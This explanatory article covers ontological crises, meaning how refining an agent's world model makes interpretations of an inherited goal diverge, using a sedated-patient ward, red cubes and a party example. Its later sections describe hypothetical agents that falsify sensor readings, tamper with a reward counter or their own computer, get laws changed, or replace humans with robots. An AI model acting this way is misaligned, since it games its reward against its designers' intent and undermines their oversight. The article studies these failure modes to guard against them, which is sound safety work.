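# Why refining a world model shrinks the region where interpretations of an inherited goal agree

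## What does it mean for interpretations of a goal to agree?

A world model, or ontology, is the set of states, objects and features that an agent, such as a person, company or computer program, uses to describe and predict its environment. A physician's world model has many thousands of features, while a thermostat's has only the temperature at its sensor. A goal marks some states in a world model as better than others. It is usually written as a utility function, which assigns each state a number, with higher numbers for better states. A goal therefore depends on the vocabulary of its model. For example, nobody can give a thermostat the goal of keeping a family healthy, because nothing in its model corresponds to a family or to health.

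A refinement of a world model separates states that the old model treated as one, as when a chemist who has known only "air" learns to tell oxygen from nitrogen. The agent then has a better model, but its goal may not be well defined in it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this problem an ontological crisis. Often the goal is still meaningful but has several interpretations, which all fit the cases its author had in mind but differ on some cases the author never considered. On new cases where the interpretations agree, the agent can carry on as before. As the model gets finer, the region where they agree tends to shrink back toward the familiar cases. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have written most about the problem in this form, though scientists and judges encountered it long before.

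### A patient who is calm and in pain

Suppose a hospital gives a carer agent the goal of keeping a patient comfortable. The agent's model has two states, calm and distressed, and the goal gives calm the value 1 and distressed the value 0. Every patient the agent has looked after so far was awake. The agent then acquires a better model, which has four states because it tracks separately whether the patient is in pain and whether the patient is sedated.

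The old distinction rested on what an observer could see. An awake patient in pain looks distressed. A sedated one, in this simplified ward, does not, whatever the patient feels. "Calm" therefore covered three of the four new states. A group of situations that a model cannot tell apart is a cell, and the refinement has broken the cell "calm" into three pieces. Here are three ways to fill in the values:

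| State in the new model | Old state | "Shows no distress" | "Is free of pain" | "Is awake and free of pain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, no pain | calm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Awake, in pain | distressed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sedated, no pain | calm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sedated, in pain | calm | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the familiar cases, which are situations of the kind for which the goal originally had a definite value. An interpretation assigns values to the states of the new model in a way that fits the inherited goal on all familiar cases. Each of the three columns is an interpretation. Two of them, "shows no distress" and "is free of pain", agree on three states and disagree on the one where the patient is sedated and in pain. Rechecking the records will not settle which is right, because they contain only patients who were awake.

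The agreement region is the set of situations to which all admissible interpretations assign the same value. An interpretation is admissible if somebody is prepared to take it seriously as a reading of the goal. In symbols, if *S* is the set of states and *A* the set of admissible interpretations, the region is {*s* in *S* : *u*(*s*) = *v*(*s*) for all *u*, *v* in *A*}. The region always contains the familiar cases, because an interpretation must fit them to count as one. By this definition, admitting another interpretation can remove states from the region but cannot add any.

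The interpretation "shows no distress" is called the pullback. It gives each new state the value of the old state it maps to. This is the obvious default, but it is a bad one in this ward because it scores a patient in silent agony as high as a patient who is well.

The fourth row describes a real clinical worry. Wojnar-Gruszka, Sega and colleagues (2022), in *Pain Assessment with the BPS and CCPOT Behavioral Pain Scales*, scored visible signs of pain 1,005 times in 81 sedated patients on ventilators in a Kraków intensive care unit. Signs appeared in about a third of the measurements taken during procedures such as turning the patient or changing a dressing, and in fewer than 7% of those taken before or after. Patients showed fewer signs when they were more deeply sedated. During a procedure, pain scores averaged 0.254 points higher on one scale and 0.363 points higher on the other for each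 step toward lighter sedation on the standard sedation scale.

These figures alone cannot show hidden pain, because deeply sedated patients might feel less pain. But *Intensive Care Nurses' Pain Management Experiences* cites earlier research in which people who had left intensive care often reported pain that they could not express while they were there. Hospitals have in effect already made the refinement. Intensive care units score pain and sedation on separate sets of scales, according to *Strategies for a Rational Use of Opioids in Critical Care Settings* (Misseri, Piattoli and colleagues, 2026), although pain remains hard to measure in a patient who cannot speak. A nurse may therefore be unsure which row of the table a patient is in, but the two readings would disagree about the fourth row even if she knew.

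### Which readings count

If we include the third column, "is awake and free of pain", the agreement region shrinks from three states to two. This interpretation is plausible, since a patient who wants to talk to her family may well say that being made unconscious would not comfort her.

The two sedated rows can be filled with zeros and ones in four ways, so the table could have a fourth column, in which a sedated patient is comfortable only when in pain. That interpretation is absurd, but it fits every past patient. If we admit every interpretation that fits the familiar cases, the region of agreement contains only those cases, both here and in any other example where unfamiliar states could take more than one value. We therefore learn very little from the size of the region until we rule out interpretations like this one by requiring some kind of simplicity or naturalness.

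People disagree about where that demand should come from. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022), Armstrong, an alignment researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an example from image recognition. A program learns from pictures of one digit above another, where a zero over a zero is labelled "zero" and a one over a one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the pictures contain hundreds, since any single curve of either zero would be enough to sort them. Armstrong argued that which readings are worth telling apart depends on what the program sees next. Pictures of a zero over a one raise the question of whether the label depends on the top digit or the bottom one, while pictures whose left and right halves do not match would raise a different question. If he is right, nobody can list the admissible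 readings once and for all before the model changes, because the list depends partly on the new model.

### Agreement about a state and agreement about an action

Two interpretations of a goal can score a patient's present state differently and still favour the same action. The patient who is sedated and in pain scores 1 on "shows no distress" and 0 on "is free of pain". Suppose the sedative will wear off within the hour. If the agent does nothing, the patient will wake in pain, which both interpretations score at 0. If it gives a painkiller now, the patient will wake without pain, which both score at 1. Both therefore rank giving the painkiller above doing nothing.

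Readings that agree about the current state can still disagree about what to do. Suppose a patient is awake and in pain, which every reading scores at 0, and the agent has two drugs: a painkiller that works half the time and a sedative that always quietens the patient but leaves the pain untouched. Under "shows no distress", the sedative has an expected value of 1 and the painkiller ½. Under "is free of pain", the sedative has an expected value of 0 and the painkiller still ½. The two readings lead to opposite treatments because the sedative takes the patient out of the agreement region. If every possible outcome of every available action lies inside the region, any two readings given the same predictions must rank the actions identically.

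Current practice in intensive care relies on this kind of practical agreement. Misseri and colleagues describe an "analgesia-first" strategy, in which clinicians control pain with opioids before they add sedatives. A ward can adopt this strategy without deciding what comfort is, because the strategy does well on either of the first two readings.

### Acting only where the readings agree

The region matters because several proposals for safe AI would keep an agent in or near it. Designers write a reward function, the numerical goal of a learning system, with particular training scenarios in mind, but the agent later meets something else, such as a new type of terrain. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, work out which true objectives could lie behind it, and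 plan to avoid risk across all of them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists ways to do this planning. The agent can choose actions whose reward varies little between candidate objectives, maximise the worst-case reward, or compare each state with a baseline.

Take the two drugs and the first two readings. A sedated patient in pain scores 1 on one reading and 0 on the other. Under the worst-case version, the agent counts this state as 0, so the sedative is worth no more than doing nothing. The unreliable painkiller is worth ½ on both readings, so the agent chooses it.

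Others propose that the agent detect unfamiliar situations and act differently in them. Benjamin Plaut, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, argues in a research agenda that no reward function designed in advance can be correct for every situation. He suggests that an agent should ask for help or fall back on a safe action when it detects an unfamiliar situation. Armstrong accepts in *Reward splintering for AI design* that several interpretations will sometimes remain after all further reflection, and recommends a conservative mix of them.

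How much such an agent can do depends on the size of the region. In the ward with three admissible readings, it could never confidently sedate anyone, even painlessly, so it would fail the patients who need deep sedation. The guidelines that Wojnar-Gruszka and colleagues follow allow deep sedation for people with severe respiratory failure whose breathing is out of step with the ventilator, and for some people with severe brain injuries.

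A capable agent has the opposite problem, because it easily leaves the region where interpretations agree. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* is a forum post about the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out the values it intends for its model Claude. The post grants that Claude and people may agree about what is good in the present world. It argues that this gives little assurance about what a future Claude would produce by searching hard for improvements, because the results could seem good to Claude and bad to people.

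### Armstrong's rule for distant situations

All these methods need a list of candidate readings. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong (2019) proposed a rule of thumb that needs no such list. A strong preference has what he calls a web of connotations, the other things that normally accompany whatever the preference is about. For "slavery", these are coercion, suffering and the wish to be free. When the connotations of a strong preference no longer occur together in some situation, Armstrong's rule automatically penalizes that situation, and the agent treats it, at least initially, as one to avoid.

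His main example is a race of servants created to want to serve, such as the house elves in a Harry Potter retelling, or Douglas Adams's talking animal that recommends its own liver to diners. Armstrong thinks some immediate choices are clear enough once such beings exist. Freeing servants who do not want to be free is pointless, and so is choosing to eat an animal that objects instead of one that does not. Whether to alter their desires over the longer run is much less clear, as is whether gentle manipulation would be any better than force. But nobody has to create such beings, since machines without consciousness could do the work and meat could be grown in vats. The earlier distinction between states and actions applies here, because people can agree on how to treat the servants today without having a settled view on whether a world with such servants is a good one.

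Armstrong admits that the rule partly overrides the person whose values the agent is supposed to serve, since that person may have no such preference for caution. He therefore makes the penalty a default that other considerations can outweigh. He notes that the old connotations of sexuality already no longer all go together, and that people may on reflection be content with the result.

Armstrong accepts the objection that this favours the status quo. He acknowledges an "explicit level of status quo bias" and defends it as prudence in deciding what our values are, saving boldness for carrying them out. One reader challenged him with the reversal heuristic, which tests a preference for the present state by asking whether we would also refuse to move toward it if we started from the alternative. The reader asked whether, if a world already existed where everyone was happy and nobody could conceive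 of liberty, we should change its people to be like us. The reader found the case ambiguous and agreed that some bias was justified, but worried that the rule, taken to an extreme, would permit only changes that leave no one worse off.

Armstrong replied that one can decline to change such beings and still prefer that they never come to exist. He was trying to work out the values of actual people, so he gave their current values a special place, and different people would have led to a different answer. He said the rule fixes those values as the starting point but doesn't require the world to stay as it is. After that, it allows gains that involve a loss for somebody. This answers the worry about extremes, but it doesn't persuade someone who doubts that our present values deserve the special place, and Armstrong did not claim that it would.

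Another reader defended Armstrong's penalty without relying on any reason for preferring the present. An agent that is good at maximising will bring about whichever situation it rates highest. If it badly overrates one of the many situations it considers, people will get that one, whereas if it underrates a situation, they only miss an opportunity. So the agent should guess low when it is unsure, and the penalty follows from the ordinary aim of satisfying people's preferences. Asked four years later whether he agreed, Armstrong said he believed he did. The same reader added that an agent needs no separate penalty if it keeps a spread of estimates instead of one best guess. In the ward, an agent that gives the first two readings equal weight already values the sedated patient in pain at ½. But this protection depends on the weights. An agent 95% sure that comfort means showing no distress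 would value the same patient at 0.95, and would pick the sedative over the painkiller that works half the time.

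## How does a new distinction make a clear goal ambiguous?

The carer agent's goal was clear until the agent could tell a sedated patient from an awake one. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong gave a general account of how this happens, which he called "model splintering". He defined what a model is, when a new model refines an old one, and when a new goal counts as a version of the old goal. With these definitions, we can work out which new distinctions make a goal ambiguous.

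### The map from new cases to old ones

In the talk slides *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong writes a model as a triple {*F*, *E*, *Q*}. *F* is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. *E* is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values that the model covers. *Q* is a probability distribution over those environments, which contains all the model's predictions. In a model of an ideal gas, *Q* gives higher probability to combinations that obey the ideal gas law, so anyone who knows three of the features can work out the fourth. *E* leaves out extreme conditions, where the law fails.

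Suppose a chemist learns that gases differ, and starts tracking the volume that the molecules themselves take up in a mole of each gas. The old environment "one litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" becomes several, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. Forgetting the extra feature maps each of these back to the old environment, and Armstrong calls this map *q*. The new model refines the old one if *q* maps at least one new environment to every old environment, and the new model's predictions, translated into the old vocabulary, are at least as good as the old ones.

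The map *q* may cover only some of the new environments. Call the set of new environments *E′*, and the part that *q* covers *E′₀*. Armstrong calls a new reward function *R′* a "refactoring" of the old reward function *R* when *R′*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*)) for every *e* in *E′₀*, meaning that the new reward equals the old one wherever a new environment corresponds to an old one. Every refactoring therefore equals the pullback on *E′₀*, and two refactorings can disagree only on the rest of *E′*.

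Much then depends on which patients *q* covers. The carer agent's old model classed sedated patients as calm. If *q* covers them, "shows no distress" is the only refactoring, and the goal is clear but wrong. If *q* covers only the awake patients in the records, the values of the sedated rows are undetermined, and all three readings in the table qualify. The goal becomes ambiguous only if the agent trusts the old goal no further than the cases for which somebody gave it a value. Armstrong recommends limiting trust in this way, and would have an AI system compare any new model directly with a model of its training environment.

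Nobody has settled in general which maps between models should count. Armstrong says most changes of model are refinements followed by improvements. An improvement keeps the same features and only makes the probabilities better, and he lists improvements among the things his mathematics does not yet handle well. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a post by a mathematician who works on category theory, traces part of the difficulty to a mismatch between the map, which records only whether an old and a new environment are compatible, and the models, whose features are linked by probabilities. Two environments can be compatible and still very unlikely to go together. The post suggests replacing the map with a joint probability distribution over the features of both models. The mathematician thinks a sensible class of maps should exist and is certain that no one has identified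 it yet. The toy examples need only the simple kind of map that forgets a feature.

### Red cubes and blue eggs

Armstrong's main example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI alignment. In it, the world contains two kinds of object. Red cubes are smooth, stay dark at night and contain palladium. Blue eggs are furred, glow in the dark and contain vanadium.

Suppose the old model records only colour and texture, and the reward is the number of red objects. A new model adds shape and glow. The old reward can now be refactored as a count of red objects, smooth objects, cubes or objects that stay dark, or as any weighted sum of these four counts whose weights add up to 1. One of Armstrong's sums gives an object one point for being a cube, half a point for being smooth and half a point for staying dark, and subtracts one point for being red. An ordinary red cube is smooth and stays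 dark, so it still scores 1 despite losing a point for its colour.

| Object | Counts red things | Counts smooth things | Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red smooth cube, dark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue furred egg, glowing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red furred cube, dark | 1 | 0 | ½ |

As long as every object is one of the two familiar kinds, it makes no difference which of these rewards the agent has. The new model can describe a blue cube, but gives it a probability of zero. Even an agent with the strange sum behaves normally. If it can see only that an object is red, it infers from *Q* that the object is also a smooth, dark cube, and scores it at 1. Two agents can agree on every object even if one judges only by colour and texture and the other only by shape and glow.

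Then a red furred cube appears, and its value is different in each of the three columns. The old cubes haven't changed, and each agent still applies its old rule correctly. But the old goal was attached to a combination of features, and the new cube has only some of them.

Some new distinctions leave a clear goal clear. Suppose an agent that used to see only red and blue learns to see four colours: red, reddish-purple, bluish-purple and blue. It finds that some of the cubes it called red are reddish-purple, and some of the eggs it called blue are bluish-purple. This splits the old categories, but all refactorings of the reward still agree on the value of every object. A reward that counted only the pure red cubes would not be a refactoring, because the reddish-purple cubes were among the old cases and each scored 1. The old features also still occur together, since every cube is smooth, dark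 and at the red end of the range. A bluish-purple cube would break that pattern, and refactorings could then disagree about its value.

### All the red objects except one

By this definition, one furred cube among a billion red cubes and a trillion blue eggs is enough to make the goal ambiguous. That might be tolerable, but it is worse that an ordinary red cube, smooth, dark and full of palladium, would have the same effect. One refactoring counts all red objects, and another counts all red objects except the new one. Both match the old reward on every old case. An agent's goal would therefore become ambiguous each time it met another copy of something it knew well, or if its training had run for a few more seconds.

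Armstrong compares this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Until that date, every green emerald anyone examines fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".

Armstrong's remedy is to count only "natural" refactorings, which match the old reward at least approximately and have a simple definition. A refinement splits the goal if it allows two natural refactorings that differ by more than some tolerance on cases that could occur. He notes that many of these terms are loose, since somebody has to choose a measure of simplicity and decide how large an error is acceptable. He suggests that it may be better to speak of degrees of naturalness and splitting.

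How simple a reward is also depends on which features the new model uses. Armstrong sees a large difference between a model that gains temperature as a feature and one that gains the divergence from some standard temperature, although both features describe the same facts. A reward that counts red objects only when the divergence is zero is very short to state in the second model, but stating it in terms of temperature requires an arbitrary-looking number.

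Filan pressed Armstrong on this in their 2022 conversation, using the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that gets longer almost every day. All the evidence that a man wants a high bank balance comes from days when the blockchain was shorter than it will be tomorrow, so it fits equally well with his wanting a high balance until tomorrow and a low one from then on. Armstrong agreed that models constantly splinter in this sense and that the number of possible readings is huge and growing, but he denied that the number of useful and acceptable readings grows with it.

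Filan asked how a program would tell the readings apart. Armstrong first suggested that the odd readings cancel out, because for every reading on which someone suddenly values the opposite, there is another on which they suddenly value the same thing twice as much. Filan answered that averaging a value with its opposite gives zero, which would leave the agent indifferent to everything. Armstrong then compared the problem to induction, where some prior preference among hypotheses is unavoidable. He said a penalty for complexity would help, but he did not want to rely on it much. He put more weight on evidence about people, namely that none of our other values reverse for no reason, and that people would say no if asked whether their values should reverse at a certain blockchain length.

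This answer is sensible, but it relies on information about human preferences, rather than the formalism, to rule out the reversed reading. Armstrong accepts that an agent can use such information only with some prior assumption about how people's statements bear on their values. The three definitions show where readings of a goal could disagree, but they don't by themselves show which disagreements are worth worrying about.

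### From a click to a smile

*Reward splintering for AI design* applies the same ideas to happiness. Armstrong treats "happiness" as a label for a set of features that usually occur together, such as joy, a sense of well-being, certain brain chemicals, smiling and saying "I am happy" in surveys. He imagines an AI system that interacts with people one at a time. After each interaction, the person clicks a button to say whether they were happy or disappointed with it, and during training the click determines the reward.

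Suppose the system starts recording whether people arrived in a good mood. This helps it predict clicks but isn't evidence that the reward is for anything else.

Next the system starts to notice smiles. It goes back over its data and finds that the people who smiled are almost exactly the people who clicked "happy". The reward could now be for clicks, for smiles or for some mixture of the two. In all the data the system has, whatever produces more clicks also produces more smiles, so it can still carry on without knowing which one is rewarded.

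The reward becomes ambiguous between clicks and smiles only after the system has seen a number of cases in which one occurs without the other. For example, one person smiles throughout but leaves without filling in the survey, while another is bored and clicks at random. A system that pestered everyone to fill in the survey on their way out might then collect more clicks but fewer smiles, so it would have to know which of the two it was meant to increase.

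Armstrong proposes a way for the system to detect this last change. The system weights each candidate reward by how closely it fits the labelled cases and how simple it is. It then compares the best score it could get on each candidate separately with the best it could get on the weighted mix. In the cube example, suppose the agent can fetch one object and gives equal weight to counting red things and counting smooth things. If it can reach only a red furred cube and a blue smooth one, it can score 1 on either reading alone, but only ½ on the mix, whichever cube it fetches. The gap of ½ is what the agent loses by not knowing which reading is right. If it can also reach an ordinary red cube, that cube scores 1 on both readings and on the mix, so the gap is zero. The measure therefore responds to disagreement about what to do, and the ward example showed that readings can agree on what to do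 even when they disagree about a patient's state.

A goal can also become ambiguous without any correlation breaking. Armstrong imagines a system that works as both police officer and social worker. In its training data, it earns reward for enforcing the law in some cases and for making people happy in others, but never for both in the same case. When it first has to arrest someone who will be miserable as a result, its training data doesn't determine how to weigh the two goals. A broader feature, such as human approval, might later cover both goals.

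Armstrong warns that people can split a word however they find useful when it is only descriptive, but that splitting a word used in a goal can leave people out of that goal. He would put a program that endlessly prints "I am happy" under a separate heading such as "simple algorithmic happiness", which harms no one. But if someone decides that people who cannot form new memories lack "true happiness", a system whose goal is happiness may then sacrifice theirs to any other end.

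### What makes the features come apart

An agent can discover a split by looking more closely at old cases or by meeting new ones, or it can cause one.

Inspecting objects more closely can make a clear goal ambiguous. Suppose the agent that counts red cubes acquires a metal detector and finds palladium in every cube that people labelled during training and vanadium in every egg. "Counts things with palladium" then becomes another possible reading of its goal. The readings agree on the labelled objects, because every refactoring has to match the old reward there. If one of the labelled cubes had contained vanadium, the palladium reading would have been ruled out. But the detector also works on objects that arrived after training, and in Armstrong's version of the story, many of those cubes contain vanadium. The agent had been treating them as ordinary cubes, and only now learns that the readings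 disagree about them.

New cases can arrive without any change in what the agent can perceive. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction co-written by Armstrong, puts most of its emphasis on these cases and attributes them to changes in the environment, whether from new technology or anything else. Armstrong told Filan that such changes lie on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a change in basic physics. The concept of a car extends easily to the new colour, because everyone agrees that it is still a car. Features that never varied during training are a particular danger. If a system learns to tell happy people from sad people, everyone in its data is human, so its reward doesn't penalise replacing them with cheerful robots.

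That replacement would be the agent's own doing, unlike an odd object that turns up by chance. Franklin and colleagues describe a system whose goal is to lower the carbon dioxide concentration measured by a network of sensors. Lower readings mean cleaner air until the system finds a way to falsify them. A faulty sensor could also break the link, but about half the time it would read too high. The system has a reason to look for situations where the readings are low but the air is not clean. Armstrong's police system is a less obvious case. During training the law is fixed, so enforcing it means stopping people from breaking it. A powerful enough system could get the law changed instead. He thinks an AI system should be especially cautious about this kind of split.

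In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong describes an AI whose own actions create a truly new case. An AI chief executive, trained to maximise its company's share price, has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The AI has planned everything that follows. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only such bears in the world, which bring them prestige, listen well and are excellent at managing their social media accounts.

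The plan separates the share price from the benefit to shareholders, which had gone together in training. Armstrong doesn't find this morally puzzling, since one can estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare it with the money they lost. Whether anyone should make such bears is a harder question, because the shareholders and the designers have never had to think about it either. The agent can ask people about a definite preference they merely failed to spell out, but if their own concepts conflict in the new case, their answer may just depend on which analogy came to mind first.

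### Holtman's cats and dogs

When Armstrong published the formalism, Koen Holtman objected in the comments that it conflated meeting unusual inputs with refining a model. Suppose a program learns to sort small colour photographs into cats and dogs, and every cat in its training set is black and every dog white. It learns to go by colour, so it misclassifies a white cat. The program has not refined anything, because its features are the same as before and it could already represent every possible picture, including white cats. Holtman would call the white cat an unusual input rather than a refinement, since refining a model is something a learning system does to itself.

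Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered if insights about one situation might apply to the other. Holtman replied that it matters for prevention. Designers can guard against unusual inputs by improving the program's surroundings or teaching it to recognise unfamiliar situations, but they have to change the learning system itself to prevent harmful refinements. He agreed that the remedies are much the same once things have gone wrong, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong said he was most interested in what an agent could do for itself, ideally without anyone switching it off.

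Armstrong and Holtman disagree partly about what "refinement" means. Armstrong's definition includes a model that keeps its old features and covers more environments, so the white cat example counts as a refinement for him. If refining a model means separating states that it used to treat as one, Holtman is right that the example involves no refinement. His example then shows that readings of a goal can diverge without a refinement, and the shades of purple show that a refinement doesn't always make them diverge. In both examples, whether the readings diverge depends on whether some case has only some of the features that used to occur together.

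An agent still needs refinement to notice the ambiguity. The cat program has learned to read the label only as colour, so it classifies the white cat as a dog and detects no ambiguity. An agent can notice that the label might have meant something else only if it also represents shape and still treats shape as a possible meaning of the label. Holtman also pointed out that in most neural networks the official list of features never changes, because learning changes only the numerical parameters. Whether such a network has refined its model therefore depends partly on what the person describing it counts as a feature.

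Holtman recommended that designers define the reward only in terms of features that every later model will keep, namely the readings of the agent's physical sensors and the commands it sends to its motors. The reward then has only one interpretation, however much the agent learns.

Holtman (2021) shows the drawback of this approach in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. He describes an agent whose reward is the number that a paperclip counter sends to its computer. The agent can raise that number by making paperclips, tampering with the counter or altering its own computer to register higher numbers. The reward is never ambiguous to the agent, but it can differ from what the designers wanted, which was paperclips. To guard against this, Holtman caps the reward at a generous estimate of what the agent could earn by making paperclips without tampering. He also puts something like burglar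 alarms around the counter and the computer, with a large penalty for setting them off. He accepts that some risk remains, because the agent's predictions may be inaccurate and it could damage its computer by mistake.

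## Why does the region of agreement contract toward familiar cases?

Readings of a goal began to disagree about a sedated patient and a furred cube once the agent could describe them. A short argument shows that these examples are typical. If an agent trusts its goal only on the familiar cases, a finer world model can never enlarge the region where all readings agree, and it shrinks that region unless the new distinction passes a simple test.

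### The argument

A world model partitions the set of all situations into cells, and an agent with that model treats all situations in a cell alike. The set counts situations as distinct even if nobody can tell them apart. Some of them are familiar cases, each with a known value.

An interpretation is any function that assigns values to situations and meets two conditions. It must give every situation in a cell the same value, because the agent cannot tell them apart, and it must give each familiar case its known value. We assume that there are at least two possible values and that the model is good enough to express the goal, so no cell contains two familiar cases with different values.

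The agreement region is then the union of all the cells that contain a familiar case. If a cell contains a familiar case, every interpretation assigns that case its known value and must assign the same value to the rest of the cell, so all interpretations agree throughout the cell. If a cell contains no familiar case, we can take any interpretation and change its value on that cell alone. The result is still constant on every cell and correct on every familiar case, so it is also an interpretation, and it disagrees with the original on the whole cell.

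Let *K* be the set of familiar cases, *P* the partition, and *P*(*s*) the cell that contains situation *s*. The region of agreement is *A*(*P*) = {*s* : *P*(*s*) contains a member of *K*}.

A refinement replaces *P* with a finer partition *Q*, in which every cell lies inside some cell of *P*. If *s* is in the new region *A*(*Q*), then its new cell contains a familiar case. The new cell lies inside the old one, so the old cell also contains that familiar case, and *s* is in *A*(*P*). The new region is therefore a subset of the old one.

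The same conclusion follows from counting interpretations. A function that is constant on the large cells is also constant on the small cells inside them, so every old interpretation is still available after the refinement. The refinement also allows new interpretations, which can shrink the region of agreement but never enlarge it.

If the agent could distinguish every situation from every other, each cell would hold a single situation and the region would contain only the familiar cases. No real agent reaches that point. If there are finitely many familiar cases and refinement continues without end, a situation stays in the region forever only if there is a familiar case the agent never learns to distinguish from it. Splitting cells cannot enlarge the region, though giving values to more cases can, and so can some kinds of new knowledge.

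The wide agreement at the start was partly an illusion, because the agent couldn't have expressed a disagreement. If an agent can only classify patients as "calm" or "distressed", exactly one interpretation of its goal fits its past patients, so agreement covers every possible patient, including many nobody had thought about.

### Eight kinds of object

The red cubes and blue eggs from earlier differ in colour, texture and shape. If we write 1 for red, smooth or cube and 0 for blue, furred or egg, an ordinary red cube is 111 and an ordinary blue egg is 000. Of the eight possible patterns, only these two are familiar, and their values are 1 and 0 respectively.

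| Features the agent notices | Cells | Cells with a familiar object | Readings, if values are 0 or 1 | Patterns on which all readings agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Colour and texture | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Colour, texture and shape | 8 | 2 | 64 | 2 |

An agent that sees only colour puts a red furred egg in the same cell as the red cubes, and its only reading of the goal gives that egg a 1. When the agent notices texture, each of its two cells splits. The red furred objects and the blue smooth objects are now in cells with no familiar members, so these four patterns drop out of the region of agreement. When it notices shape, the red smooth egg and the blue furred cube drop out too. The region halves at each step because the three features never vary independently among the familiar objects.

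The region of agreement still shrinks from eight patterns to four to two if we exclude the absurd readings, which make up most of the 64 in the last row. Suppose we admit only the plausible readings that go by a single feature, so that the agent is counting red things, smooth things or cubes. With one feature noticed, there is one such reading, and it covers all eight patterns. With two features, there are two readings, which agree on the four patterns where colour and texture match. With three, there are three readings, which agree only on 000 and 111.

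The shorter list does remove Goodman's "grue" puzzle. Suppose the agent starts to notice whether an object arrived before or after training ended. Every object that arrives after training then falls outside the region if we admit every reading, but the region stays the same if we admit only single-feature readings. The date of arrival cannot be a reading by itself, because the familiar cubes and eggs have different values even though they all arrived during training.

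But the restriction that rules out the date can also exclude an important feature. Armstrong's system for telling happy people from sad ones was trained only on humans, so "is human" cannot be a single-feature reading of happiness either. Readings based on smiles or cheerful speech remain, and they agree in classifying a cheerful robot as happy, though they are probably all wrong.

The counting version of the proof still works for a restricted list of readings, as long as refining the model never rules out a reading that was admissible before. If our measure of simplicity changes with the model, an old reading may drop off the list, and the region of agreement can then grow.

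### Which distinctions do no harm

The proof also shows exactly what a new distinction removes from the region of agreement when every reading is admissible. When a cell with a familiar case splits, the parts that contain a familiar case stay in the region and the other parts leave it. When a cell without a familiar case splits, the region doesn't change, because the cell was already outside it. A distinction therefore leaves the region intact if and only if every part of every familiar cell it splits contains a familiar case.

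The shades of purple pass this test because the familiar objects included both red and reddish-purple cubes. Survey respondents' mood also passes if those who clicked "happy" and those who clicked "disappointed" each included some people who arrived cheerful and some who arrived gloomy. Sedation fails because "calm" splits into three parts and the past patients are all in one of them.

Two distinctions can each be harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose the familiar red cubes were all either large and heavy or small and light. An agent that learns to distinguish only size, or only weight, divides red cubes into two parts that both contain familiar cubes. An agent that learns both distinctions has four parts, and two of them, large light cubes and small heavy ones, contain nothing familiar. Whichever distinction the agent learns second creates these unfamiliar parts, so whether a distinction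 is harmless depends on what else the agent can already tell apart.

An agent can run the test on its own records if they contain enough detail. If the ward had kept video of its past patients, the agent could check whether any had been sedated. If the ward had recorded only the words "calm" and "distressed", the agent could not sort the old cases into the new cells, and it would not know which parts were familiar.

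### Indifferent, or unable to tell?

All of this assumes that when somebody gives a value to a cell, that value applies only to the cell's familiar members. Someone who rejects this assumption can use the pullback, which always yields one answer.

Both policies fit what the person said. A nurse who tells the agent that calm is good may mean that any calm patient is fine, whatever the reason for the calm. Or she may never have had to think about a patient who was calm and in pain. If her model has a single state for calm, she will state her goal in the same words whether she is indifferent between calm with pain and calm without it or cannot tell them apart.

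Decision analysts, who help people choose by writing down probabilities and utilities, assume that when a state is split, its parts need new values. Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, give the example of a host deciding whether to hold a party indoors or outdoors. The chance of rain is 0.4. An outdoor party is worth 0 in rain, the worst outcome, and 1 in sun, the best. An indoor party is worth 0.67 in rain and 0.57 in sun. The expected value is 0.60 outdoors and 0.61 indoors, so the host should choose indoors.

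The analyst next splits "rain" into downpour and drizzle, each with a probability of 0.2, and asks the host how good each outcome would be. The host is not yet sure, but the best estimates are these:

| | Downpour | Drizzle | Sunny | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Indoors | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The party should now be outdoors, because the host has noticed that drizzle is not as bad as a downpour. The forecast chance of rain of any kind is still 0.4.

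Under the pullback, downpour and drizzle would both have kept the value of rain, and the party would have stayed indoors. In general, if the parts of a state inherit its value and their probabilities add up to its old probability, the expected value of every existing action stays the same. Someone who uses the pullback may predict better after a refinement, but can never learn from the split itself that the old value was too crude.

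There is also a position between these two. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study agents who are unsure of their own values and can think harder about an option before choosing it. Suppose such an agent splits an option into two parts that it had not distinguished before. Their main condition is that the option's old value should equal the value the agent expects to find on reflection:

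*U*₀ = E[*q u*₁ + (1 − *q*) *u*₂]

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values the agent will settle on for the two parts, and *q* is the probability of the first part, given that one of the two occurs. The old value constrains only an average of *u*₁ and *u*₂, so the two can differ.

The host's indoor values satisfy this condition, since 0.67 is halfway between 0.72 and 0.62. The outdoor values don't, because their average is 0.05 and the host originally valued outdoor rain at 0. A host who had followed the condition would have valued outdoor rain at 0.05 and chosen the garden from the start.

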